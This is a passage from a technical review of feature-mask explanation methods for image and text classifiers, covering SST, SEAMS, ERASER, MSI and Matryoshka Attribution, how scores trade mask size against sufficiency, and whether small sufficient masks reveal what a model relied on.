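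Bassan and colleagues set $\lambda = 1$ and tuned $\xi$, and their choices illustrate how little one can infer about the final masks from such weights. For handwritten digits they used $\xi = 10^{-7}$, and the final masks kept only 1.4% of the pixels, even though the size term looks negligible beside the other two. If the 784 scores average 0.5, it is about 0.00004. One likely reason for the small masks is that Adam, the training algorithm, rescales gradients, so a tiny penalty can still strongly change parameters that no other term affects.

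The experiments compared SST with three methods that explain ordinary networks: Anchors, Carter and colleagues' SIS, and the gradient search of Fong and Vedaldi. The datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet. The table gives the share of the input each method kept and its sufficiency rate under the adversarial attack, which could change each dropped pixel by at most 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1.

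| Method | MNIST: kept | Rate | CIFAR-10: kept | Rate | ImageNet: kept | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIS | 2.35% | 98.1% | 0.87% | 84.6% | 0.15% | 77.3% |
| SST | 1.42% | 99.3% | 12.99% | 90.4% | 0.46% | 80.9% |
| Anchors | 8.98% | 97.5% | 20.88% | 86.5% | 20.29% | 88.9% |
| Gradient search | 40.36% | 97.6% | 60.70% | 92.4% | 78.97% | 90.9% |

On ImageNet, methods with larger masks produce sufficient masks more often, as a trade-off would predict. But gradient search keeps about 170 times as much of the image as SST, and its masks are sufficient only ten percentage points more often. On MNIST there is no trade-off between the methods, because SST has both the smallest masks and the highest rate of sufficiency. On CIFAR-10, SST beats Anchors on both measures. The trade-off applies to the best masks for one network, and to the settings of a single method to the extent that it finds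 good masks. If a method finds poor masks, another method can find masks that are both smaller and more often sufficient.

SST's results may also be due to its use of a different network. The other three methods explained networks with ordinary training, whereas an SST mask explains a network that has learned to predict from few features. The SST network's accuracy was 0.15 points higher than the ordinary network's on MNIST, but 1.96 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 4.7 points lower on ImageNet. A smaller SST mask could therefore result from a better search for features or from a network that needs fewer of them. Running SIS on the SST network would help to separate these explanations.

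A bigger worry is that the kept pixels may have contributed little. On ImageNet, the masks kept 0.46% of a 224 × 224 photograph, or about 230 pixels, and the attack could change all the others. In *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues attacked two vision transformers by changing only 5% of the pixels, each by at most 0.03. The share of images whose label changed depended on which pixels an attribution method had picked, but it was at least 85% on one network and 56% on the other. An attack that can change over 99% of the pixels, and by four times as much, should do more damage, but in the SST experiments it left 77% to 81% of the labels intact. The networks differ, but the SST attack was probably too weak to find many of the fill-ins that flip the label. Bassan and colleagues' tables also have no row for an empty mask, which would show how many labels survive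 the attack with nothing kept. When they trained an ImageNet network with small random changes in place of the attack, the masks kept only 0.07% of the image, and 80.1% of the labels were still intact.

### One network for each fill-in

On MNIST, Bassan and colleagues trained a separate network for each form of sufficiency and then tested its masks under all three.

| Fill-in during training | Pixels kept | Rate under attack | Rate with random values | Rate with black pixels |
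|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 1.42% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 11.8% |
| Random values | 0.65% | 98.9% | 99.1% | 8.2% |
| Black | 23.69% | 98.9% | 98.4% | 96.5% |

A mask with 0.65% of the pixels keeps about five, which on a black background preserve the label about as often as guessing among ten digits would. The same masks do well when the other pixels are replaced with random values because, according to the paper's appendix, those values stayed close to the originals, so the rest of the digit remained visible. To preserve the label on a black background, masks had to keep about 186 pixels, which lowers sparsity from 0.99 to 0.76. This is the only row in the table where the kept pixels are clearly sufficient on their own.

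The language experiments used BERT on IMDB film reviews and SNLI sentence pairs, with the MASK token and random tokens as fill-ins.

| Method | IMDB: kept | Rate, MASK | Rate, random | SNLI: kept | Rate, MASK | Rate, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 1.1% | 39.6% | 89.1% | 10.0% | 40.2% | 35.2% |
| SIS | 22.6% | 97.9% | 89.0% | 12.7% | 49.3% | 44.8% |
| SST trained with MASK | 29.0% | 98.1% | 75.7% | 39.0% | 95.9% | 44.8% |
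| SST trained with random tokens | 49.7% | 77.7% | 95.7% | 53.7% | 93.1% | 95.4% |

SST's masks are the largest here. On IMDB, SIS uses fewer words than the first SST network, yet matches it when the fill-in is the MASK token and beats it by 13 points when the fill-in is random tokens. SST has a large advantage on SNLI, but the 49.3% for SIS is surprisingly low, given that SIS only returns masks that pass its own check. This suggests that its search used a different fill-in or tolerance from the test.

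SST's clearest advantage is speed. It produces a mask in about a thousandth of a second, while the other methods took 15 to 160 seconds per text. Slower training offsets some of this gain, taking about four times as long as ordinary training on ImageNet.

### Why the masks drift towards half the input

Bassan and colleagues traced this trade-off for one method by training MNIST networks with black fill-in and different values of $\xi$. A larger $\xi$ gave smaller masks with lower sufficiency rates, as expected. As $\xi$ approached zero, the masks levelled off at 50% of the pixels, although we might have expected them to grow until they kept every pixel, because the full mask is always sufficient.

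Bassan and colleagues attribute this to the threshold. Before training, the explanation output is essentially random, with scores on both sides of 0.5, so a cut at 0.5 keeps about half the features. The network can probably learn to recognise a digit from an arbitrary half of it, since 24% can be enough. The sufficiency term then produces no correction and the size term has almost no weight, so the scores stay roughly where they started. With a different threshold, the mask would presumably settle at a different size.

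A mask that keeps about half the input may therefore mean only that the explanation output never learned anything, which casts doubt on some of the other results. On CIFAR-10, masks trained with black fill-in kept 50.8% of the pixels and had a sufficiency rate of 89.8%. Masks trained with unrestricted random values kept 50.75%, but their sufficiency rate was only 16.0%, so that network had settled at half the pixels without learning to choose sufficient ones. The language networks trained with random tokens kept 49.7% and 53.7% of the text. Bassan and colleagues attribute these large masks to the difficulty of coping with random tokens. That may be right, but an untrained output would have produced masks of similar size.

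Mask size also varies with settings that have little to do with the model's reasoning. On CIFAR-10, changing only the attack's step size moved the average mask between 7.2% and 19.7% of the pixels, while the sufficiency rate stayed between 89% and 91%. Mask size didn't vary regularly with step size, so much of the variation is probably noise from training. A twofold difference in mask size between two SST networks is therefore weak evidence that one needs less of the image.

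### Letting the search choose the size

SEAMS, the method that Trędowicz and colleagues propose, explains an already trained image model and learns the size of the mask along with its shape. It starts with a non-negative value $u_i$ for each pixel, rescales these values so that their mean equals a budget $\alpha$, and cuts off anything above 1:

$$M_i = \min\left(1,\; \alpha\,\frac{u_i}{\operatorname{mean}(u)}\right).$$

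With four pixels, $u = (3, 1, 0, 0)$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, rescaling gives (1.5, 0.5, 0, 0) and the cut gives (1, 0.5, 0, 0). Raising one pixel's value lowers all the others, and this competition drives most of the mask close to 0 or 1 without a separate threshold. The search adjusts the pixel values and $\alpha$ together to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g(\tilde{x}) - g(x)\|^2 + 2\alpha,$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is a randomly shifted, cropped or recoloured version of the masked image and $g$ is whichever output we want to preserve. It can be the probability of the label, the model's summary vector for the whole image, or its vectors for all the patches.

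On ten test images, the average budget for preserving the label's probability was between 1.0% and 1.7%, depending on the model. Preserving the summary vector took between 2.0% and 11.3%. It makes sense that a whole vector needs more of the image than a single probability. But although SEAMS learns $\alpha$, the weight on the size penalty is chosen by hand, and it is 2 for both targets even though the squared error of a vector is on a different scale from that of a probability. Some of the difference in mask size could come from this mismatch, which is the problem that led Fong and colleagues to give up the weighted sum.

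The budget $\alpha$ also affects the fill-in. SEAMS replaces a fully dropped pixel with a mixture of a heavily distorted copy of the image (weight $\alpha$) and a blurred copy (weight $1 - \alpha$). The search begins at $\alpha = 0.25$, where the distorted copy makes up a quarter of the mixture. At $\alpha = 0.015$ the mixture is nearly all blurred copy, which preserves the coarse layout of the image. The test may therefore get easier as the mask shrinks, which would make small masks look more sufficient than they would under a constant fill-in.

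Trędowicz and colleagues also tested the masks with a different fill-in, which estimates each dropped pixel from its surroundings and adds noise. They kept the 10% of pixels that each method ranked highest and measured the average probability of the label. On a standard vision transformer, this was 74.2% for SEAMS, 56.4% for the best competing method and 23.7% for extremal perturbations. The last figure is low for a method designed to maximise the score at a fixed mask size. Its smooth masks and reliance on blur may both have put it at a disadvantage.

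Running SEAMS for 500 steps instead of 50 lowered its average probability on this test from 79.6% to 73.1% across 100 images. Trędowicz and colleagues explain that a longer search makes the mask sparser, and a sparser mask ranks fewer pixels. If a mask keeps 1.5% of the image and the test keeps 10%, 85% of the tested pixels come from outside the mask, where the scores are close to zero and their order means little. A method can therefore score worse on a fixed-size test because it found a smaller mask, even if that mask is sufficient at its own size.

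## Can mask size and sufficiency be combined in one score?

Suppose mask A keeps 20% of an image, and the model gives the original label a probability of 0.8 on the masked version. Mask B keeps 5%, but the probability falls to 0.3. To rank them with one number, we have to decide how large a drop in probability to accept for a smaller mask, and two simple formulas give opposite rankings.

| Mask | Area $a$ | Probability $p$ | $\log a - \log p$ (lower is better) | $p - a$ (higher is better) |
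|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.80 | −1.39 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.30 | −1.79 | 0.25 |

The log ratio depends only on $a/p$, so halving the area offsets halving the probability. B has a quarter of A's area and three-eighths of its probability, so B scores better. In the difference, one percentage point of area counts as much as one point of probability. B saves 15 points of area but loses 50 of probability, so A scores better.

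Changing the weights reverses either ranking. The score $p - \lambda a$ ranks B first when $\lambda$ exceeds 3.33, and $w \log a - \log p$ ranks A first when $w$ is below about 0.71. The model's behaviour does not determine how much weight mask size should have relative to sufficiency.

### Comparing masks of equal size

We can avoid deciding how much sufficiency to trade for a smaller mask by comparing only masks of the same size. *FlowX* (2022), which explains graph neural networks, argues for this because sparser explanations tend to preserve less of the model's confidence. *Structural Explanations for Graph Neural Networks using HSIC* (2023) agrees, but notes that researchers often can't fully control sparsity, so it plots fidelity against sparsity for explanations limited to at most 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the nodes.

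Equal sparsity makes two methods comparable on the same input, but comparing one method's results across inputs is still unfair, as *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks: An Experimental Survey* (2022) points out. At a sparsity of 0.8, a mask can be sufficient for the film review, which needs one word, but not for the all-praise review, which needs five under deletion. This difference comes from the reviews, and the method may have done equally well on both.

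### Averaging over several sizes

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) introduced a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each label. Its sufficiency score, which Hase and colleagues later used, is the drop in probability when the model is given only the selected words, so lower is better. Its comprehensiveness score is the drop in probability when those words are removed.

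"ERASER: A Benchmark to Evaluate Rationalized NLP Models" turns word scores into masks in two ways. It either keeps as many words as human annotators marked on average in that dataset, or takes the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% and averages the results. On film reviews, the averaged sufficiency score, where lower is better, was 0.093 for LIME, 0.097 for attention weights, 0.112 for gradients and 0.330 for a random ranking. On e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, attention weights scored 0.583, worse than the random ranking's 0.487.

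Averaging the loss in probability over several mask sizes controls for size but doesn't reward a method for needing fewer words. Suppose one method's masks lower the probability by 0.5 at each of the three smallest sizes and by nothing at the two largest, while another's lower it by 0.3 at every size. Both average 0.3, but only the first method produces masks that preserve the full probability. Negative values can also cancel out losses in the average. On MultiRC, LIME averaged −0.079, so the model was on average more confident with the selected words than with the whole text.

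An average across mask sizes can use one ranking or a separate mask for each size. ERASER cuts a single ranking at different points, so each mask contains all the smaller ones. Hase and colleagues search for a new mask at each size, which helps when the best one-word mask isn't part of the best two-word mask. DeYoung and colleagues, who created ERASER, don't combine its measures into an overall ranking of models, so they call their leaderboard a "results board".

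### The log ratio

The log ratio in the opening example comes from Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*. They draw the smallest rectangle that contains the whole salient region, crop the image to it, stretch the crop to the classifier's input size and compute

$$s = \log(\max(a, 0.05)) - \log p.$$

Here $a$ is the rectangle's share of the image and $p$ is the probability of the requested class. Cropping avoids having to fill in masked pixels, but it means $a$ isn't the mask's density. For example, a mask of two pixels in opposite corners has almost zero density, but its rectangle is the whole image. The floor of 0.05 keeps the score stable for tiny crops, so shrinking a crop below 5% of the image doesn't improve the score.

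Dabkowski and Gal tested the score on ImageNet with the classifier GoogLeNet.

| Source of the crop | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Whole image | 1.366 |
| Central box covering half the image | 0.645 |
| Gradient map | 0.451 |
| Excitation backpropagation | 0.415 |
| Dabkowski and Gal's masking model | 0.318 |
| Boxes drawn by people | 0.284 |

The central box is the same for every image, yet it achieves more than two-thirds of the masking model's improvement over the whole image. Its score is 0.72 lower than the whole image's, and 0.69 of that is $\log 2$, the reward for halving the area. The classifier's probabilities barely changed. A good score therefore needs to be compared with the score of a fixed box of similar size.

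*Black-Box Saliency Map Generation Using Bayesian Optimisation* (2020) objects that the score penalises a map that covers a whole dog compared with one that covers only its face, since the face is enough for classification. A test of minimality should penalise the larger map for that reason. The objection makes sense if the goal is to locate the dog. The paper's alternative measures how much of the map falls inside a known box around the object, but not whether the model needs the pixels in that box.

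### Products and harmonic means

Some scores make the relative weight of size and sufficiency harder to see. *GStarX* (2022) multiplies the loss of confidence on the kept part of a graph by the density of the explanation. Suppose the model's original probability is 0.9, and it falls by 0.1 with mask A (density 0.2) and by 0.6 with mask B (density 0.05). The penalties are then 0.02 and 0.03. B loses two-thirds of the original probability, but its low density keeps the penalty for insufficiency small. The full score, H-Fidelity, also rewards explanations whose removal lowers the model's confidence.

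*Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (2021) proposes a harmonic mean for heatmaps called ADCC. As *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) writes it,

$$\text{ADCC} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{\text{Coh}} + \frac{1}{1 - \text{Com}} + \frac{1}{1 - \text{AD}}},$$

where AD is the average drop in confidence on the masked image, Com is the total size of the map's values, and Coh is high if the method produces a similar map when it explains the masked image. One very low component drags the whole score down, so a map that keeps everything does badly. However, *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) shows that naive maps can do well on both size and confidence, and so get a misleadingly high ADCC.

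### A difference with a size penalty

Singh, Barsky and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth*, propose Minimality-Sufficiency Integration (MSI), which subtracts a mask's density from a "base score". They first cut the heatmap at a threshold $\alpha_{\min}$ and then compute

$$\text{MSI} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(K - R) + (A_{\text{show}} - A_{\text{hide}})\big] - \text{density}.$$

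$K$ is the classifier's accuracy on the kept pixels alone, and $R$ is its accuracy on the rest of the image alone. $A_{\text{show}}$ is the average accuracy when only pixels above the cut are kept, as the cut rises from $\alpha_{\min}$ to 1. $A_{\text{hide}}$ is the average accuracy when everything below $\alpha_{\min}$ is removed and the remaining pixels are then deleted from the highest value down. The last two terms test whether the heatmap ranks pixels well within the mask.

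A binary mask gives all the kept features the same value, so $A_{\text{show}}$ equals $K$ and $A_{\text{hide}}$ is the accuracy on an empty input. For the ten-word film review, we count accuracy as 1 if the label is positive and 0 otherwise.

| Kept words | $K$ | $R$ | Base score | Density | MSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| funny, moving | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
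| superb, funny | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| superb, funny, moving | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| all ten | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| none | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

MSI ranks {superb, funny} first, although this mask isn't minimal. Like the term for dropped features in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, $R$ favours masks whose removal leaves too little to produce the label. The "minimality" in MSI's name is therefore neither subset-minimality nor cardinality-minimality. Singh and colleagues designed MSI partly for images with several valid explanations, because ordinary deletion tests give a mask a lower score when a second explanation remains in the image. $R$ also penalises such masks, so MSI only partly removes the problem.

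MSI separates masks that other tests can't. Singh and colleagues show two masks for the same handwritten digit with insertion scores of 0.981 and 0.986, where the insertion score is the average accuracy as pixels return from most to least important. The masks have densities of 0.247 and 0.887, and MSI scores of 0.617 and −0.019. Their base scores are almost equal, at 0.864 and 0.868, so nearly all of the MSI gap comes from density. Reporting density beside the insertion score would have shown the same difference.

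In their main experiments, Singh and colleagues compared their own method, LAX, with five class activation mapping (CAM) methods, which build a heatmap from a network's internal feature maps. They used a ResNet18 classifier and three datasets: handwritten digits moved to random positions on noisy backgrounds, CUB-200 (photographs of birds) and CIFAR-10.

| Method | CUB-200: base | Density | MSI | CIFAR-10: base | Density | MSI |
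|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.244 | 0.264 | −0.019 | 0.374 | 0.599 | −0.225 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.230 | 0.256 | −0.026 | 0.353 | 0.576 | −0.222 |
| Layer-CAM | 0.243 | 0.275 | −0.031 | 0.364 | 0.596 | −0.232 |
| KPCA-CAM | 0.058 | 0.148 | −0.091 | −0.094 | 0.272 | −0.367 |
| Finer-CAM | 0.197 | 0.221 | −0.023 | 0.347 | 0.553 | −0.206 |
| LAX | 0.445 | 0.265 | 0.180 | 0.345 | 0.337 | 0.007 |

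On CUB-200, KPCA-CAM has the smallest masks but the lowest MSI, because its masks preserve so little accuracy. Ranking it last seems right, but that rank depends on giving density a weight of 1. With a weight of 2, KPCA-CAM moves up to second.

If we trust MSI, the CIFAR-10 heatmaps from all five CAM methods are worse than keeping every pixel. A map that keeps every pixel has a density of 1 and a base score equal to the classifier's accuracy on full images minus its accuracy on blank ones. The other metrics in the same comparison imply an accuracy of about 0.94 on full images. Accuracy on blank images should be about 0.10, because the classifier gives the same answer for every blank image and any fixed answer is right on 10% of a balanced ten-class dataset. Keeping every pixel should therefore give an MSI of about −0.16, which is better than the score of any of the five methods.

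MSI also measures accuracy against the correct label. If the classifier misclassifies an image, a mask that preserves the wrong prediction gets no credit, although it is sufficient in the usual sense.

### Tuning the threshold and training for the score

Singh and colleagues acknowledge that MSI is sensitive to the threshold and recommend searching for the threshold that maximises MSI. On the review's scaled Shapley map, raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.5 increases MSI from 0.23 to 0.40. The search would therefore select 0.5, giving a smaller mask from the same map.

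If the same images are used to choose the threshold and calculate the final score, the score will tend to be too high. A shared threshold can also favour some methods over others. On CIFAR-10, the threshold of 0.4 keeps 60% of the pixels for Grad-CAM and 27% for KPCA-CAM, partly because their values have different distributions. It would be fairer to choose a threshold for each method on one set of images and compare the methods on another.

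LAX also has an advantage on MSI because of how it is trained. It adds a small network to a frozen classifier, and the network learns to output a heatmap. The training loss penalises both wrong predictions on the masked image and heatmaps that spread their weight over many pixels. Singh and colleagues say they designed LAX to optimise MSI's objective directly, whereas the CAM methods had no such training. LAX's high MSI therefore shows that the training worked, but it is weak evidence that LAX's explanations are better in general.

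Other metrics give mixed support. LAX also had the best insertion and deletion scores on the digits. On CIFAR-10 it had the best insertion scores, but Grad-CAM did better on deletion, with an accuracy of 0.384 against 0.581 for LAX (lower is better). Singh and colleagues suggest, as a possible reason, that the images contain several informative regions. LAX may also have missed evidence that the classifier normally uses.

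Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, argue that if a metric really represents the quality of an explanation, it is reasonable to search for the explanation that scores best on it. They averaged comprehensiveness and sufficiency over every possible number of words, then searched for word rankings that maximised average comprehensiveness minus average sufficiency. On film-review sentences, their search scored 0.720 and LIME scored 0.649. They report that the search also did well on average on several other metrics, and they found no strong evidence that it was exploiting quirks of the model.

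They also point out that for any explanation method, somebody can invent a metric that ranks it first. So when the same people propose a method and a metric, the useful evidence comes from tests that the method wasn't built to pass.

### How the spacing of sizes changes an average

Averaging sufficiency over mask sizes also implicitly trades size against sufficiency, at a rate that depends on how much weight each range of sizes gets. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Matryoshka Attribution* while explaining language models. Their features are internal components, such as attention heads, or the connections between them. They drop a feature by replacing its value with the one it has on a different prompt.

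The MAttr method learns one score per component. Each training step draws a random budget $k$ and shifts all the scores by the same amount so that the soft mask values add up to $k$. It then adjusts the scores so that the partly masked model still gives the original answer. This produces a single ranking of components, in which each smaller mask is contained in every larger one.

Arora and colleagues used a benchmark that tests ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the components. Its main score, CPR, is the area under the curve with size on a linear scale. They add a second score, compactness, which uses a logarithmic scale.

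| Share of components kept | Weight on a linear scale | Weight on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | 33% |
| 1% to 10% | 9% | 33% |
| 10% to 50% | 40% | 23% |
| 50% to 100% | 50% | 10% |

Suppose one method preserves 70% of the model's behaviour at every size up to half the components, and another preserves nothing up to 10% of the components and everything from 20% upwards. With straight lines between the tested sizes, the second method has the higher linear average (0.85 to 0.77), but the first has the higher logarithmic average (0.72 to 0.28). Arora and colleagues note that even a random ranking scores about 0.25 on the linear scale, because its curve rises from about 0 to 1 between half the components and all of them. On the log scale, the same rise adds only 0.05.

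In Arora and colleagues' validation results for connections between components, MAttr has an average CPR of 6.59, and EAP-IG, a gradient-based method, has 1.56. But EAP-IG scores higher on compactness, at about 0.93 compared with 0.83 for MAttr. The reversal is due partly to spacing and partly to how the scores measure sufficiency. CPR uses the model's margin between two answers, which can grow beyond its original value, while compactness depends only on which answer is ahead. When the training budgets were instead drawn from a logarithmic distribution, MAttr's compactness rose to about 0.92 and its CPR fell to 6.29, so the method did better at the sizes emphasised in training.

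### When to show the whole trade-off

If one method's explanations are more sufficient than another's at every mask size, we can rank the two methods without deciding how to trade sufficiency against size. *Transitivity Recovering Decompositions* (2023) reports that its explanations of image classifiers had higher fidelity than those of general graph explainers at every sparsity level tested. Any weighted average of fidelity over those levels would also rank its explanations higher.

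One number is also enough when the explanation's use determines the mask size. If a moderator has time to read only ten highlighted words, we can compare methods at ten words and ignore the rest of the curve. Without such a limit, curves that cross are more informative than their averages, because they show at which sizes each method is better.

When a method returns a single mask and so has no curve, we can plot each mask's size against its sufficiency and discard every mask that another one *dominates*, meaning the other is at least as good on both measures and better on one. A third mask with an area of 0.25 and a probability of 0.7 would rank below mask A under any reasonable score. A and B would both remain, since neither dominates the other. This approach also keeps masks that a weighted sum can never choose, such as {funny} under the stricter film-review classifier.

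For Singh and colleagues' results, we can measure sufficiency by the base score. On the digits, only LAX and KPCA-CAM remain once we remove the dominated methods. LAX has a base score of 0.787 and a density of 0.205, while KPCA-CAM has a base score of 0.316 and a density of 0.187. Few people would give up that much accuracy to remove about 2% of the pixels. On CIFAR-10, none of the six methods dominates another, so their order depends entirely on the weight we give to density.

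## Does a small sufficient mask show what the model relied on?

It's tempting to read a small sufficient mask as an account of how the model reached its answer. For the ten-word film review and the mask {superb}, the argument goes like this:

1. The classifier labels "superb" alone positive, just as it labels the whole review.
2. So it used "superb" when it processed the whole review.
3. So it used little else.
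4. So its reasoning is simple.

A sufficiency test checks only the first claim. Each later claim needs its own evidence, because it can be false even when the ones before it are true.

### A masked input can trigger a different computation

Suppose a classifier applies the original rule to texts of at least five words, but labels a shorter text positive only if it contains "film". Under deletion, {film} is sufficient for the ten-word review. Its sparsity is 0.9, and it is cardinality-minimal because the empty text is negative. But "film" didn't affect the label of the full review, which was positive because of "superb", "funny" and "moving". The mask {superb} isn't sufficient, since a one-word text without "film" is negative.

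Trained image classifiers can behave as if they followed a rule like this. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) shows a photograph that ResNet50 labels "ladybug" with a confidence of 0.46. The label stays the same under a mask that keeps a small set of pixels and replaces all the others with zeros. Restoring 10 or 20 more of the original pixels (the paper gives both numbers) changes the label to a young newt, and restoring the rest changes it back. On the full photograph, other pixels outside the mask must at least outweigh the ones that suggest a newt.

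A sufficient mask can also keep the label but lose most of the confidence. For a photograph of a washbasin, the network's confidence was 0.04 on the sufficient mask, compared with 0.6 on the whole image. Across three networks and three datasets, Kelly and Chockler needed about 4% of an image on average to keep the label. They needed about 53% for a mask that also matched the original confidence and whose removal changed the label. The 53% figure probably overstates how much of the image the networks use, because the procedure adds pixels in order of rank until the confidence agrees to four decimal places, and so can include many irrelevant pixels.

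### The search discards backup evidence

"Superb" does count towards the label under the original classifier, but a minimal-mask search drops the backup evidence, "funny" and "moving", by design. High sparsity can therefore mean that the model used several independent pieces of evidence.

*Minimal Sufficient Views* (2024) reports three to six separate sufficient regions in its example photographs for a ResNet-101 network. For cats, the regions included the left and right eyes and ears. A mask that showed one eye could be the same size for this network as for a network that relied on only that eye.

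### A few features can feed a complicated rule

Now suppose a classifier uses a parity rule: it labels a text positive if it contains an odd number of the words "superb", "funny" and "moving". The review contains all three, so it is positive. Under deletion, {superb} is sufficient with a sparsity of 0.9, as for the original classifier. But deleting any one of the three words from the full review leaves two and makes the label negative, so all three are necessary, and the mask shows only one.

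Filling in the dropped words differently corrects the size of the mask. If each dropped word returns with probability 1/2, keeping one or two of the three words preserves the label only half the time, which is no better than keeping none. Keeping all three always preserves it, so the mask now contains every word the classifier uses, and the sparsity is 0.7.

The fourth claim still doesn't follow, because sparsity depends on how many features the mask keeps, and a simple rule and a complicated one can use the same features. If we insist on certainty, a classifier that requires all three words gets the same three-word mask as the parity classifier under this fill-in. We can reproduce its rule by giving each word one point and requiring three points. No such points system can reproduce parity, because the effect of each word reverses whenever another is added or removed. A simple rule can also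 need a large mask. The all-praise review's sparsity can't exceed 0.5 under deletion, although its classifier only counts words of praise up to five.

### Overinterpretation

The second claim, that the model used the kept features on the full input, matters most in a dispute about image classifiers. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) argued from small masks that these classifiers rely on patterns that mean nothing to people. They define "overinterpretation" as a classifier finding strong evidence for a class in parts of an image with no meaningful content.

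The SIS search was run on three networks trained on CIFAR-10, whose images have 1,024 pixels each. It replaced removed pixels with the mean colour, and each mask had to keep the network's confidence in its label at 99% or more. The average mask kept less than 5% of the pixels, or about 50, and looked like scattered dots. On ImageNet, with a confidence threshold of 90%, masks for the network Inception v3 kept an average of 9% of the image. Many of the kept pixels lay outside the object. The mask for a pizza followed the edge of the plate and the table, and the mask for a traffic light consisted of sky.

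To check whether such pixels carry real information, Carter and colleagues used the removal step of SIS to pick the best 5% of pixels in every CIFAR-10 image. They tested the original networks on only these pixels, then trained new networks on only these pixels. For comparison, they trained networks on a random 5%. The table gives the accuracy on test images.

| Network | Whole images | Selected 5%, original network | Selected 5%, new network | Random 5%, new network |
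|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 50.3% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 95.0% | 51.3% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 92.6% | 53.7% |

The original networks lost almost no accuracy when 95% of each image was removed, and on average they were slightly more confident with the selected pixels than with the whole image. With a random 5% of pixels, their accuracy was about 10%, the same as guessing, so the result depends on which pixels remain. A new Inception v3 trained on a selected 10% of the pixels in each ImageNet image reached 71.4% accuracy, compared with about 77% for the standard network on whole images.

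People did much worse. Four participants each classified 100 CIFAR-10 images with 5% of the pixels showing, then the same images with 30% and 50%. At 5%, their average accuracy was 19.2%, compared with 10% for guessing and about 94% for people on whole images. The sample was small and the participants had no practice with masked images, but neither easily explains such a large gap. *On the Minimal Recognizable Image Patch* (2020) reports a similar result for connected patches. People usually could not recognise the smallest patches that a specially designed network could.

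Carter and colleagues also found that misclassified images had smaller masks than correctly classified images at every confidence threshold they tried. This is surprising because the networks were less confident on the misclassified images, so we would expect them to need more pixels to reach a given threshold. They took the smaller masks as a sign that reliance on sparse patterns causes real errors.

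### Real signal or unfamiliar input?

Carter and colleagues conclude that the selected pixels are valid statistical patterns in the dataset. A network can learn the task from them, and the patterns hold on test images. Pixels selected using one architecture also worked for training another in all six pairings tested.

This is good evidence that the pixels contain information about the class. It is weaker evidence that the original networks used them on whole images, which would have to be tested on whole images. Networks retrained on even a random 5% of pixels reach about 50% accuracy, although the original networks could not classify images from them. The selection itself may also have helped the retrained networks. A network that had already processed the whole image chose the pixels, so their arrangement could have revealed its answer, a problem known as encoding.

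The rival explanation is that an image with 95% of its pixels blanked out is out of distribution, and the search finds whichever pixels happen to push one network's output towards the label. The best evidence for this comes from the same paper. One ResNet18 classified its own selected pixels with 94.8% accuracy. A second ResNet18, trained on the same data from a different random start, reached only 25.8% on those pixels. ResNet20 reached 29.2% and VGG16 27.5%.

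Carter and colleagues explain this by supposing that the dataset offers many patterns and each network learns to rely on different ones. As evidence, they report that ensembles, which average the outputs of several networks, needed larger masks. This would happen if an ensemble required several patterns at once. But it would also happen if each network responded arbitrarily to blank images, since one set of pixels would have to push all the networks toward the same class.

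Their other remedy was to drop a random 20% of pixels from every image in training and testing. This produced larger masks and raised accuracy on corrupted images by five to six points, but lowered it on ordinary images by one to three points. These results fit both explanations too, since training of this kind may break up spurious patterns, as they suggest, or make the network's behaviour on incomplete images less arbitrary.

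The two explanations are compatible. The pixels probably carry signal, and the search probably also exploits the quirks of each network. We could test how much the original network depended on the selected pixels by removing them from the whole image and seeing whether the label changes.

### Results on newer models

The closest thing to a repeat on newer image models is *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, in which Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) searched for small sufficient masks on 1,000 ImageNet images with 15 models, including vision transformers. They didn't retrain networks on the kept pixels or show those pixels to people. The table gives, for five of the models, the average share of the image needed to keep the model's label.

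| Model | Type | Correctly classified | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA Giant | transformer | 5.2% | 6.5% |
| ViT Large | transformer | 9.8% | 11.1% |
| ConvNext-V2 Huge v1 | convolutional | 4.8% | 6.1% |
| ResNet152-D | convolutional | 13.0% | 15.5% |
| Inception V3 | convolutional | 23.1% | 27.1% |

Newer networks can also have small masks. EVA Giant, a transformer with about a billion parameters, needs less than a quarter of the area that Inception V3 does. If small masks meant simple reasoning, EVA Giant would reason more simply than Inception V3.

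Masks for different models also overlapped little. Kelly and colleagues measured overlap with the Dice coefficient, which is 0 for masks with no shared pixels and 1 for identical masks. The average coefficient ranged from 0.14 to 0.30 when they compared the most accurate model of each architecture.

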